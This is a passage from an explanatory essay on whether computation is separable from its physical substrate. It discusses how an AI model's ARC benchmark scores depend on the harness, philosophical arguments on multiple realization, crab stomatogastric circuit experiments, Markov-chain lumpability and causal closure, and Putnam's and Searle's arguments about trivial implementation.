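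| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness and barely changed them in the Provider Adapter, so it makes little sense to credit fixed shares of the score to the model and the harness. In large tests of other models, changing the GPU affected accuracy far less.

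The model relies on its environment here, and that environment is software. Anyone with the harness's code can copy it exactly and run it on another suitable computer, so the gap is not evidence that the model depends on the physics of a chip. In terms of Beer's equations, the hidden reasoning is part of the agent's state, which the Provider Adapter preserves between requests and the Standard harness does not. Nobody could have predicted either score from the weights without knowing how the harness handled that state.

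Public claims about the model often left this out. OpenAI's announcement quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, a figure ARC Prize measured in the Provider Adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's lead was still large but was 55 points rather than 92.

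ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A harness can also add abilities. A third harness let Astra write and run programs, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If ARC Prize had used only the Standard harness, Astra would have seemed unable to master much of the benchmark, even though it could score nearly 100% when the software preserved its reasoning.

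## Can different materials carry out the computation of a nervous system?

Unlike a software harness, a nervous system has only ever worked in living cells, so whether another material could carry out the same computation is partly a philosophical question. Experiments on crabs and lobsters also provide relevant evidence.

### The argument from multiple realization

Multiple realization is the occurrence of the same function in physically different systems. The philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the idea into debates about the mind in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, his opponents held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state that scientists would eventually discover. Putnam (1967) pointed to the great variety of animals that seem to feel pain. If pain were one physical and chemical state, a dog, a lizard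 and an octopus would all have to be in that state whenever they were in pain. He thought it much more likely that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. People who hold this view are called functionalists.

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, banknotes or entries in a bank's records. These have no interesting physical property in common, so nobody can restate a law about money as a law about one kind of physical thing.

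By this argument, if the same nervous system function occurs in different materials, whatever explains it must be something those materials share. The explanation then need not mention any particular material, and the function is separable from its substrate. But finding the function in two materials would not show that every material would work, just as building bridges from steel and wood does not show that they can be built from sand.

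### The same function, or only the same word?

The argument depends on its first premise, that the same function occurs in different materials. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, doubt that neuroscience supports this premise. Researchers who map brains routinely compare species. Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 map of the human cortex is still a common reference, drew on 55 species of mammal and gave the same numbers to areas he thought corresponded. Much research on human vision uses macaque monkeys. These methods would make little sense if each species performed its mental functions in its own way.

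Bechtel and Mundale also suspect that people compare minds more loosely than they compare brains. A human and an octopus can both be hungry if "hunger" means any state that makes an animal look for food. Their brains may also match when compared that loosely. In a closer comparison their brains differ, but so does their hunger, since they want different foods and seek them in different ways.

*Testing Multiple Realizability* replies that related species are the wrong evidence. A macaque's visual areas resemble a human's because both species inherited them from a common ancestor, so a fair test would look at traits that evolved independently. This answers the point about brain maps well, but it does not address the uneven comparison of minds and brains.

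Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter standard in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). An alleged case of multiple realization fails if the systems don't do quite the same thing, or if they do it by the same mechanism, in which case their other differences are irrelevant. For example, a brass key and a steel key both open a lock by their shape, so the difference in metal is irrelevant. A keypad works differently, but it also does something slightly different, because anyone who learns the code can get in.

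Any two systems, including two human brains, differ in function if examined closely enough. Bechtel and Mundale accept that sameness depends on the purpose of the comparison. A useful test therefore has to specify in advance which function to compare and how closely the systems must match. This is hard for pain or hunger, but much easier for a small circuit with a regular output.

### One rhythm from many settings

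Crabs and lobsters filter food with a part of the stomach whose muscles contract in a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm. A small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, produces this rhythm. In each cycle, a group of pacemaker neurons fires first, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group called PY. The pacemakers inhibit LP and PY, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends.

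Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the parts of this circuit have to be set. They simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron for the pacemakers, one for LP and one for PY. They used five versions of the first, five of the second and six of the third. The circuit also had seven synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Each could have any of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron almost still. The number of combinations was

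(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 20,250,000

About 20% of these circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of the cycle and of each neuron's burst. All 15 measures were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The successful circuits were very different. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. The standard for success was fairly loose, since it allowed cycles from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds long. But when the researchers picked three successful circuits and looked for others within 10% of each on every measure, they found between 207 and 633 matches for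 each.

These results come from models, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits can establish how real ones are built. But there is some direct evidence of variation. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements showing that the strength of a single electrical current in the same identifiable neuron differed severalfold between animals.

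An explanation of the rhythm therefore doesn't have to list one animal's exact settings. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, though, the circuits are more like the two metal keys than the keypad, because they all work by inhibition and rebound. They also all represent the same living material.

Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) came closer to changing the material in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*. They connected living crab neurons, one at a time, to a neuron simulated on a computer, so that each inhibited the other. The living neurons had very different electrical properties, but with suitable connection strengths and an added artificial current, the pairs could produce similar rhythms. A computer can therefore take the place of one neuron in a pair that produces a simple alternating rhythm. But these pairs did not control a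 stomach, and the simulated neuron had to reproduce only electrical effects.

### Faster in the warm, with the same proportions

Researchers can use the same circuit to test reliance on the environment. In summer, *Cancer borealis*, a crab of the Atlantic coast of North America, can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in a single day. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) removed the stomach's nervous system from seven of these crabs and gradually warmed each one from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles a second.

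The relative timing hardly changed. Tang and colleagues measured when each neuron started and stopped firing as a fraction of the cycle, called its phase:

phase = delay from the start of the cycle / length of the cycle

If a neuron starts halfway through a cycle that lasts one second, its delay is half a second. When the cycle shortens to half a second, the delay has to shrink to a quarter of a second to keep the same phase. To compare the effects of temperature, the researchers used a ratio called Q₁₀:

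Q₁₀ = (value at T + 10 °C) / (value at T)

A Q₁₀ of 1 means temperature has no effect. The rhythm's frequency had a Q₁₀ of 2.32, while the five phases had values between 0.94 and 1.04, none significantly different from 1.

This would be easy to explain if warmth sped up every process equally. Suppose the state x of the circuit follows the equation

dx/dt = cF(x)

where only c depends on temperature. Doubling c makes the circuit pass through the same states twice as fast, so every phase stays the same. But the processes that the researchers measured in the LP neuron had Q₁₀ values from 1.56 to 3.78. Over 16 degrees, a process at the low end roughly doubles, while one at the high end increases about eightfold.

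Tang and colleagues suggest that the opposing effects of two currents nearly cancel. After inhibition ends, I_h makes LP fire sooner and I_A delays it, and both currents become stronger and faster as the temperature rises. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, tested the role of I_h by blocking it with caesium. LP's phase no longer stayed constant as the temperature rose, so the circuit does rely on this current. But LP fired earlier in the cycle, whereas blocking a current that hastens firing should have made it fire later. The account of two opposing currents must therefore be incomplete, perhaps because the caesium also affected the other neurons.

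Temperature compensation isn't automatic. Tang and colleagues took 1,270 model pacemaker neurons that all fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C, and gave the rates of all their currents a Q₁₀ of 2. Only 60.5% kept bursting at every temperature down to 7 °C and sped up steadily as the temperature rose. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020) reports that, for a model of the whole circuit, suitable combinations of 31 current strengths and 24 Q₁₀ values exist but are virtually impossible to find at random, so the researchers used an optimization procedure to find them.

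The compensation also has limits. Tang and colleagues stopped at 23 °C, but *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), from the same laboratory, reports that at more extreme temperatures the rhythm in isolated ganglia eventually broke down, then returned when the temperature went back to normal. Above 23 °C the phases also differed more from crab to crab, so circuits that had seemed equivalent were not. Signals from elsewhere in the nervous system can extend the working range of such circuits, and *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* describes how they can restore a rhythm that has failed because of a change in temperature.

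The crab's working temperature range is still wider than that of Thompson's tone discriminator. This is expected, since the crab's ancestors had to digest food in both warm and cold water.

Between 7 and 23 °C, predicting the speed of the crab's rhythm requires knowing the temperature, but predicting the order and relative timing of its neurons' firing does not. Whether the circuit counts as separable from its temperature therefore depends on whether speed is part of its function. Fewer designs can perform a function that has more requirements. All 1,270 model neurons could burst at one temperature, but about 40% failed when they had to burst across the whole range.

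### What a replacement neuron would have to do

Philosophers have long imagined replacing a brain's cells with chips, one at a time. Zenon Pylyshyn wrote in 1980 that if each chip turned inputs into outputs exactly as the original cell did, you would probably keep speaking as you do now. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, objects that a cell's function limits which materials can perform it, and that a neuron has many more functions than sending all-or-nothing electrical pulses, or spikes.

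One of her examples is ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between astrocytes, cells that regulate neurons' activity. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons fire less and contributes to sleepiness. Inside neurons, ATP is converted into another molecule that changes how they respond to later signals. Nitric oxide, a gas, affects neurons without passing through synapses. A chip that replaced one neuron in a living brain would need to release and detect such chemicals, and to change with experience as the neuron would have.

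A functionalist can reply that this is a problem only while the chip has living neighbours. If engineers replaced every cell, they could represent the concentration of nitric oxide with numbers, provided the simulated gas built up, spread and decayed on the right schedule. Cao answers that this schedule may be impossible to meet. Speed is part of a brain's function, because an animal has to react in time, and simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. Her answer is strong if brain function depends on individual molecules, but much weaker if average concentrations are enough.

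Cao limits her claim to the whole range of mental states in an ordinary animal. For narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, she is agnostic or even optimistic about other materials, and she cites the success of artificial neural networks as models of parts of perception. She considers herself a functionalist. She thinks causes and effects define mental states, but that only something very like a brain may have the right ones. Other functionalists see a problem with this view. If the definition of pain includes every chemical detail of a human neuron, then an octopus can't feel pain, which is the kind of conclusion Putnam wanted to avoid.

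Neurons can also affect one another through electric fields. The currents around active neurons create a field in the surrounding fluid, which changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) applied electric fields to slices of rat brain and recorded how the neurons responded. The fields changed the voltage by less than half a millivolt in neurons that were not firing, but they could strongly influence when active neurons fired, especially if the field fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

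A wiring diagram of synapses would leave out the effect of these electric fields, much as the logic diagram of Thompson's circuit left out the influence of cells with no path to the output. A simulation can include the effect by calculating the field at each point from the surrounding currents and adjusting each neuron's voltage accordingly. The experiment shows that fields affect the timing of spikes. To show that an animal relies on them, researchers would have to cancel the fields without changing the synapses and find that the animal did worse at some task.

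### Can another material afford the energy?

Thagard (2022), in *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism*, raises the more practical objection that thought experiments about minds in other materials usually ignore the energy needed to process information. He argues that accounting for this energy makes multiple realization much more limited than the thought experiments suggest. He does accept that octopus and human brains both perceive and infer, and that a word processor runs equally well on different brands of computer.

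Energy limits what can evolve, because a crab whose stomach rhythm needed a kilowatt would starve. But a laboratory could supply a kilowatt to a circuit that produced the same rhythm, and the power consumption wouldn't change the order in which the circuit's neurons fired. A material's energy use rules it out in principle only if the function includes a limit on energy use, or if the machine would overheat or run too slowly.

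*Questioning computationalism*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, discusses a larger role for energy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has suggested that neurons have to compete for their food, and that this competition may be essential for intelligence. The post replies that a program can simulate competition, as genetic algorithms have done for decades. This is a reasonable answer if the competition matters because of how it organizes the brain. But simulating competition doesn't reduce the energy a computer uses, so the reply doesn't address Thagard's practical point.

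### Does the brain have a software level?

The arguments so far concern particular chemicals, fields and costs. EuanMcLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, combines many such details into a general case. His target is the claim that a computer on Earth could simulate a human brain in real time, using a simplified description, and produce the same conscious experience. For this to work, the simplified description must predict its own future. If s₁ is the full physical state of the brain, s₂ is a later state, and a(s) keeps only the details in the description, there must be a program P for which

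P(a(s₁)) = a(s₂)

once the brain's sensory inputs are taken into account. EuanMcLean calls this causal closure. A list of which neurons are firing isn't causally closed if ATP also affects which ones fire next. Adding ATP to the description helps, but its movements depend on temperature, electric fields and other factors, so the description keeps growing.

EuanMcLean also gives reasons to expect this from evolution. Computers keep software separate from hardware so the same program can run on many machines, but a brain never has to load a different mind. The separation also takes energy. And evolution builds new abilities out of whatever is already there, like a hurried programmer who adds lines throughout an existing program instead of writing a separate module.

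In the comments on the post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that no interesting system is perfectly closed. For example, his laptop had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, but nobody would include it in a model of a laptop. EuanMcLean agreed that closure is a matter of degree, but argued that brains are less closed than people expect. Rafael Harth wanted evidence that some neglected mechanism plays a major part in the brain's computation, since ATP fluctuations might only add errors. EuanMcLean replied that there are so many candidates that at least one is likely to matter. Seth Herd, who described a 23-year career in computational neuroscience, thought that most of the extra complexity keeps information flowing between neurons. He argued that if consciousness depended on all of it, an external magnetic field or a salt imbalance would knock people out.

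The crab's stomach gives Herd's side some support, because a description in terms of phases remains accurate even when warmth changes the underlying currents severalfold. This doesn't settle the question for human brains, which do far more than repeat one pattern.

Steven Byrnes objected to the demand for an exact match. If a building manager raised the heating from 20 to 20.1 °C, tiny changes in Byrnes's brain would eventually send his thoughts in another direction, but it would still be his mind. He compared this with running the video game Super Mario 64 on two chips that round numbers differently. The same sequence of button presses will eventually lead to different results, but both chips are running the same game. The language models that gave different texts on different GPUs, with similar accuracy, are another example. EuanMcLean's argument is a strong one against copying one person's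 exact train of thought, but as another commenter, JBlack, pointed out, it doesn't follow that no simulated brain could be conscious. EuanMcLean replied that he had not yet argued for that.

In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru (2025) defend what they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but argue that the computation is inseparable from the biology. A programmer can ignore an ordinary computer's transistors, but they argue that in a brain, processes at every scale from molecules to whole regions shape one another, partly because this saves energy. Brains also combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in chemicals and electric fields. Milinkovic and Aru consider both features essential to consciousness.

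Some of this is compatible with functionalism. *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, a blog post that makes points similar to Byrnes's, observes that algorithms can include continuous quantities and randomness, and that a mechanical adder has no software to separate from its hardware but still adds. The post predicts that a fast enough computer could in principle replace the 99.8% of neurons in the central nervous system that don't deal directly with the senses or muscles. No computer could replace a spleen this way, because a spleen's job isn't to process information. Nobody can do this experiment, but the prediction makes clear what a functionalist expects.

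The disagreement is about how much biological detail such a computer would need. If processes at different scales affect one another, a model may have to include several scales. To prove that no simpler description is enough, Milinkovic and Aru would need to show that every description short of the full biology fails to predict what the brain does. Current evidence rules out some very simple descriptions, such as a list of spikes and synapses, at least for exact predictions.

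### Would consciousness have to be a mortal computation?

One argument tries to get from functionalism itself to the conclusion that ordinary computers can't be conscious. Kleiner, in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, borrows Hinton's term for computation that is tied to one device. Kleiner calls a computation immortal if it consists of standard operations, such as those in a processor's instruction set, and mortal if it doesn't. Let c be the computation that functionalists identify with some experience, such as pain. The argument then has four steps:

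1. Every creature that can feel pain can carry out c.
2. If c is a computer program, anything that can carry out c can also carry out the standard operations that the program is made of.
3. Some animal can feel pain but can't carry out those operations, because nobody can program it.
4. Therefore c is not a program. Since programmers can write any computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) performs as a program, c is not one of those either, and must be mortal.

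The second step is doubtful because the same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion when addition replaces pain and a mechanical adder replaces the animal. The adder can add, but it can't run a processor's instructions, so it would follow that addition isn't a program and that no Turing machine can perform it.

Kleiner distinguishes a computation from the mathematical function it calculates, so he could reply that the adder and a laptop calculate the same function by different computations. That reply would defend the second step but weaken the first. If a computation includes the exact operations that produce a result, functionalists have no reason to think every creature in pain carries out the same computation. They can say the creatures share something less specific, but a program might share that too. As with hunger in humans and octopuses, the conclusion depends on describing the two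 sides at different levels of detail.

Kleiner notes that nobody yet has a positive definition of mortal computation. It might be an ordinary computation whose details the programmer doesn't know, or one that goes beyond what a Turing machine does. Only the second fits his conclusion about c. He also allows that an immortal computation might be able to realize a mortal one. In that case, consciousness could be mortal in his sense and still occur in a digital computer.

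## Does being able to simulate a system make it separable from its physics?

Thompson's circuit relied on an unidentified electrical effect, OpenAI's linear network on rounding, and the crab's stomach rhythm on currents that change with temperature. Someone who thinks all such systems are separable can answer every case by adding the missing physics to the model. The expanded model is again an abstract description, a set of quantities and rules for updating them that any computer with enough memory and time can run.

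So far, the evidence mostly supports this reply. Badash and colleagues' program reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Thompson and Layzell's simulation of the tone discriminator failed, but probably because it left out the effect they had not identified, and nobody has suggested that this effect is impossible to compute.

The reply assumes that a digital computer can approximate the physics closely enough. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) defends computational explanations of the mind but leaves open whether minds depend on continuous or even uncomputable processes. This worry is small for electronic circuits, because noise limits how many digits of a voltage can affect the circuit's behavior.

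### What a simulation takes from the device

*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) describes how one physical system simulates another. Someone describes the target system with a physical theory, translates the description into a program, runs it on a computer, and translates the result back into a statement about the target. The result can be trusted only as far as the theory, so simulating a system still requires knowing its physics.

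For an evolved circuit, that knowledge may include measurements of one particular chip. A model that includes the chip's stray capacitances still describes the substrate, so the circuit is not separable by the definition used so far. A defender of the reply can correctly object that a measured capacitance is only a number, and that a computer can use it without the chip. A rounding rule is also a written fact about machines, but it requires much less information from the device. It takes a few lines and holds for every GPU of one type, while a full physical model might require separate measurements of every transistor on a single chip.

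A successful simulation shows that a computer can calculate a system's behaviour. It does not show whether a description much smaller than the full physics exists, because the simulation may include all of the physics, or whether people could use such a description. Jonas and Kording had a complete simulation of a microprocessor, but their methods failed to explain the processor.

### Grouping states together

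Whether a particular detail can be left out is a question with an exact test, at least for a Markov chain, which is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The test sorts the detailed states into groups. The groups form a self-sufficient description if, for any two states i and j in the same group and for every group H,

probability of moving from i into H = probability of moving from j into H

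Mathematicians call a chain with this property lumpable. *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018) credits the early work to Kemeny and Snell. Lumpability is a version of EuanMcLean's causal closure for systems that involve chance, since it requires that the future of the simplified description be predictable from that description alone.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the test with a chain that has three states, a, b and c. Group A contains a and b, and group B contains only c. The chain passes if a and b have the same probability of moving to c.

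Suppose a moves to c with probability 0.1 and b moves to c with probability 0.5. Someone who knows only that the system is in A, and thinks a and b equally likely, will forecast a move to B with probability 0.3. The true probability is always either 0.1 or 0.5, so knowing whether the system is in a or b would improve the forecast.

If a and b never change into each other, a description that uses only the groups also has to keep track of how long the system has been in A. The longer the system stays in A, the more likely it is to be in a, because a system in b would probably have left. The chance of a move to B is 0.3 at the first step, about 0.24 at the second if the system is still in A, and about 0.19 at the third if it is still there.

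If a and b both move to c with probability 0.3, none of this is necessary, because the chance of a move to B is 0.3 whatever the history. States a and b may still differ physically, and the system may switch between them often or rarely, but neither fact affects when it reaches B.

Digital circuits pass this kind of test because all the voltages that count as a 0 have the same effect on the next gate. Thompson's circuit fails it if its states are grouped by the logical values of its cells, because the same values can lead to either output. Also grouping the states by how long the input has been high makes the prediction correct.

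A failed test therefore rules out only one grouping. There are 52 ways to sort five states into groups and 115,975 ways to sort ten, so checking every grouping soon becomes impossible. Most groupings fail, and Rosas and colleagues call lumpability the exception rather than the rule. But someone who claims that a system has no usable abstract description needs a reason to think that every grouping with far fewer groups than states fails.

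### Groups that nearly match

Real devices rarely satisfy an equation exactly. Suppose a moves to c with probability 0.29, b moves to c with probability 0.31, and a simplified model uses 0.3 for both. Each step adds at most 0.01 to the error in the forecast probability of being in B. After n steps the error is at most 0.01n, a bound that is too loose to be useful beyond the first few dozen steps.

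The actual error can be far smaller. If c returns to A with probability 0.3, each step also shrinks any existing error to 40% of its size, because 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. The total then never exceeds

0.01 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.01 / 0.6 ≈ 0.017

According to *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024), researchers have seldom studied formal bounds on the error when a chain's states cannot be grouped exactly. The paper shows that existing bounds are, in general, as tight as possible for forecasts of the state at a given time, but not for the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run.

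A simplified description isn't automatically more reliable when the system consists of several almost separate parts, with only rare moves between them. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) found that, for chains of this kind, the error from one method of building the simplified chain can reach the limit for chains in general.

Whether a system is separable from its physics depends on whether it shrinks or enlarges small errors. A digital gate shrinks them, while the layered analogue system in Wright and colleagues' example enlarges them. A language model can enlarge them when the question is about its exact words and shrink them when it is about its average accuracy. Horsman and colleagues similarly require only that the physical result come within some distance ε of the abstract one, where ε depends on the purpose. They warn that errors can build up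 when one inexact operation follows another.

### When a large-scale process runs like software

Rosas and colleagues extend the idea to systems whose future depends on their past as well as their present state. Let X be the detailed process and Z a simplified one calculated from it, such as a count or an average. Imagine two forecasters who both predict the future of Z. The first sees only the past of Z, while the second sees the past of X. If the second never has an advantage, Z is informationally closed:

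I(past of X ; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

Here I measures how much the past of X reveals about the future of Z to someone who already knows the past of Z.

Rosas and colleagues then construct the simplest machine each forecaster could use. Its states are groups of histories that lead to the same forecast. If the two machines match, they call Z causally closed and compare it to software, because everything that affects Z's future is visible in Z itself. They prove that causal and informational closure always occur together.

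Their third condition, computational closure, compares the machine that predicts Z from Z's past with the machine that predicts X from X's past. Z is computationally closed if grouping the states of the X machine produces the Z machine. When Z depends only on the present state of X, the first two kinds of closure guarantee computational closure, but it does not guarantee them.

A chain with four states shows why. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. From 1 or 3, the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability. From 2 or 4, it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. The Z machine then has a single state, which is a grouping of the X machine's states, so the process is computationally closed. But the detailed state determines the next group.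 A researcher who recorded only the groups would think her description was complete, and would be surprised that setting the system to state 1 always produced an A next.

Rosas and colleagues also apply the theory to a model of gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules, there are about 1.1 trillion possible arrangements but only 41 possible counts of molecules in the first chamber. If the count is z, it falls by one with probability qz/40, whichever molecules are there. The count is therefore closed, and a computer can simulate it exactly without tracking individual molecules.

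Their example closest to a brain is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. It has n neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and its connections store a few patterns. Let Z_μ be the overlap between the network's current activity and pattern μ, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. The total input to neuron j is

h_j = sum over all stored patterns of (neuron j's value in pattern μ) × Z_μ

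The overlaps thus determine every neuron's chance of being on at the next step. For a network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns, these chances can be calculated from five overlaps instead of the states of all 1,000 neurons.

This works because the formula for the connection weights uses only the stored patterns. In a trained network or a manufactured device, other influences may act on the neurons, adding terms that the overlaps leave out. Rosas and colleagues' examples are all models with known rules, and many of the models are highly symmetrical. They acknowledge that the theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the machines may be too big to estimate. So the theory clearly defines software-like behaviour in nature, but it provides little evidence yet of how common that behaviour is.

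Closure alone is also too easy to achieve. A description that puts every state in one group is always closed, and so is one that tracks a part of the system that produces only random noise. A useful description must also include the behaviour that someone wants to explain.

Closure also does not make a system separable from its hardware. Suppose a and b both move to c with probability 0.3 on one chip and 0.4 on another. The groups are closed on both chips, but the forecast still requires knowing which chip is in use. Rosas and colleagues make the related point that their approach does not establish substrate independence, since the detailed physics determines which large-scale processes a material can support.

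### Can a rock run any program?

Other philosophers worry that computational descriptions are too easy to find. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation that has a finite number of states. The first version of his argument covers only computations that take no input.

Chalmers explains the argument using an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. Let s₁ to s₇ be its states during the seven minutes. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the program does. Other definitions would match it to other programs. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him ran the word processor WordStar. If these claims were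 right, every function would occur in every material, and calling a system separable would be uninformative.

Chalmers replies that a program specifies what would happen, as well as what did happen. If wind had cooled the rock at 12:03, the rock might not have gone on to the state the program requires. The program may also have states that this run never reached, and no part of the rock corresponds to them. Lumpability has a similar requirement, because it compares the probabilities of all the states in a group, even those the system never visited.

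He then shows that this reply isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which always runs through the same sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each position of the dial can stand for a different starting state of the program, and the clock supplies the steps that follow. Such a rock satisfies the "what would happen" conditions for any program without input.

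Programs with input are harder to match, but a device can match them by keeping a record of everything it receives. For example, a program might check whether each number it receives is prime and then output 0 either way. A device that always outputs 0 would count as running this program if it had a dial and a record of its inputs, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

Chalmers therefore requires the program's state to have several parts, such as the squares of a grid or the variables in a calculation. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the device, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. A device could meet this requirement by keeping records only if every region stored the previous contents of all the others. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as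 long, which is more than any real device could store.

This rules out rocks and walls, but Chalmers admits that an impossibly large record-keeping device would still count as running the program, and he isn't sure how to exclude it. He also admits that the rule about separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers sometimes move a variable from one part of memory to another.

A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, objects to the mapping instead. By Putnam's reasoning, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on could run any program, with each number standing for one step. But writing out what the numbers stand for would mean listing the program's steps, so the numbers would contribute nothing. Sutter and colleagues' complicated mappings between networks and explanations raised the same problem.

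Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one particular run. This may matter for consciousness, if one thinks an experience can depend only on what actually happens in a brain. It matters much less for explanation, because an abstraction has to let us predict what a system does with inputs it has not yet received, and a match with one past run can't be used to predict that.

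One device can fit several computational descriptions. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, asks whether any theory of implementation can avoid implying that one system implements several automata at once. He argues elsewhere that such cases undermine the view that having a mind is just a matter of running the right computation. Chalmers accepts that a system can implement several computations and sees no problem with this, because each description is still either true or false of the device. His answer is sufficient for predicting what the gate does, since both readings give the same voltages.

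### Does computing need a user?

*Physical Computing* (2022) contrasts Horsman and colleagues' theory of computing with the "simple mapping account", which mainly requires the physical system's states and changes to mirror those of the computation. Horsman and colleagues also require something to encode the problem in the device and decode the result. To add 01 and 10, for example, a computer's user has the machine set certain voltages, lets the physics change them, and reads the new voltages as 11. In their theory, if nothing encodes or decodes, the system is only undergoing physical change, as a rock does.

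The user need not be human or conscious, and one computer can use another. Horsman and colleagues insist that the presence of a user is an objective question. They compare a computer without a user to Egyptian hieroglyphs in the centuries when nobody could read them. The hieroglyphs could have communicated something but did not. Horsman and colleagues also require a well-tested theory of the device, and *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) describes computers as usually highly engineered.

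These conditions exclude rocks, but they are hard to apply to systems that nobody designed. Thompson could encode tones as voltages and decode the answers, but he had no theory of the circuit's internal physics. His tests of its inputs and outputs might count as a theory of the whole device, in which case the circuit computes. It is hard to say what the user of the crab's stomach would be. But the crab's rhythm keeps its proportions as the water warms, whether or not we call it a computation, so separability doesn't depend on finding a user.

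### Conrad's price of programmability

In *The Price of Programmability* (1988), the computer scientist Michael Conrad argued that a computing system can't be highly programmable, highly efficient and highly evolvable all at once. His argument gives a reason to expect that evolution and training won't produce systems with small descriptions, even if such descriptions are useful and engineers can build systems that have them.

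According to notes on Conrad's paper in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, a system is effectively programmable if its user's manual is finite. For the manual to stay accurate, each component must do what the manual describes and nothing else. Designers therefore have to suppress interactions that might have done useful work, which makes the system less efficient.

Conventional programs are hard to evolve because one wrong character usually stops them from working, so a search that makes random changes rarely finds a slightly better version. Conrad thought that redundancy helps because it gives evolution more directions to move in. If no change to a design's first two properties can improve it, a change to a third still might. Conrad later argued in *The geometry of evolution* (1990) that some structures suit variation and selection better than others, and that evolution can favour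 such structures.

The strongest evidence is for a conflict between programmability and efficiency. Taalas's chip reportedly gains speed and saves power by running only one language model. The chip loses programmability, but the model is just as separable from its physics. Conrad's argument is about programmability, so it applies to separability only in systems where losing programmability also reduces separability.

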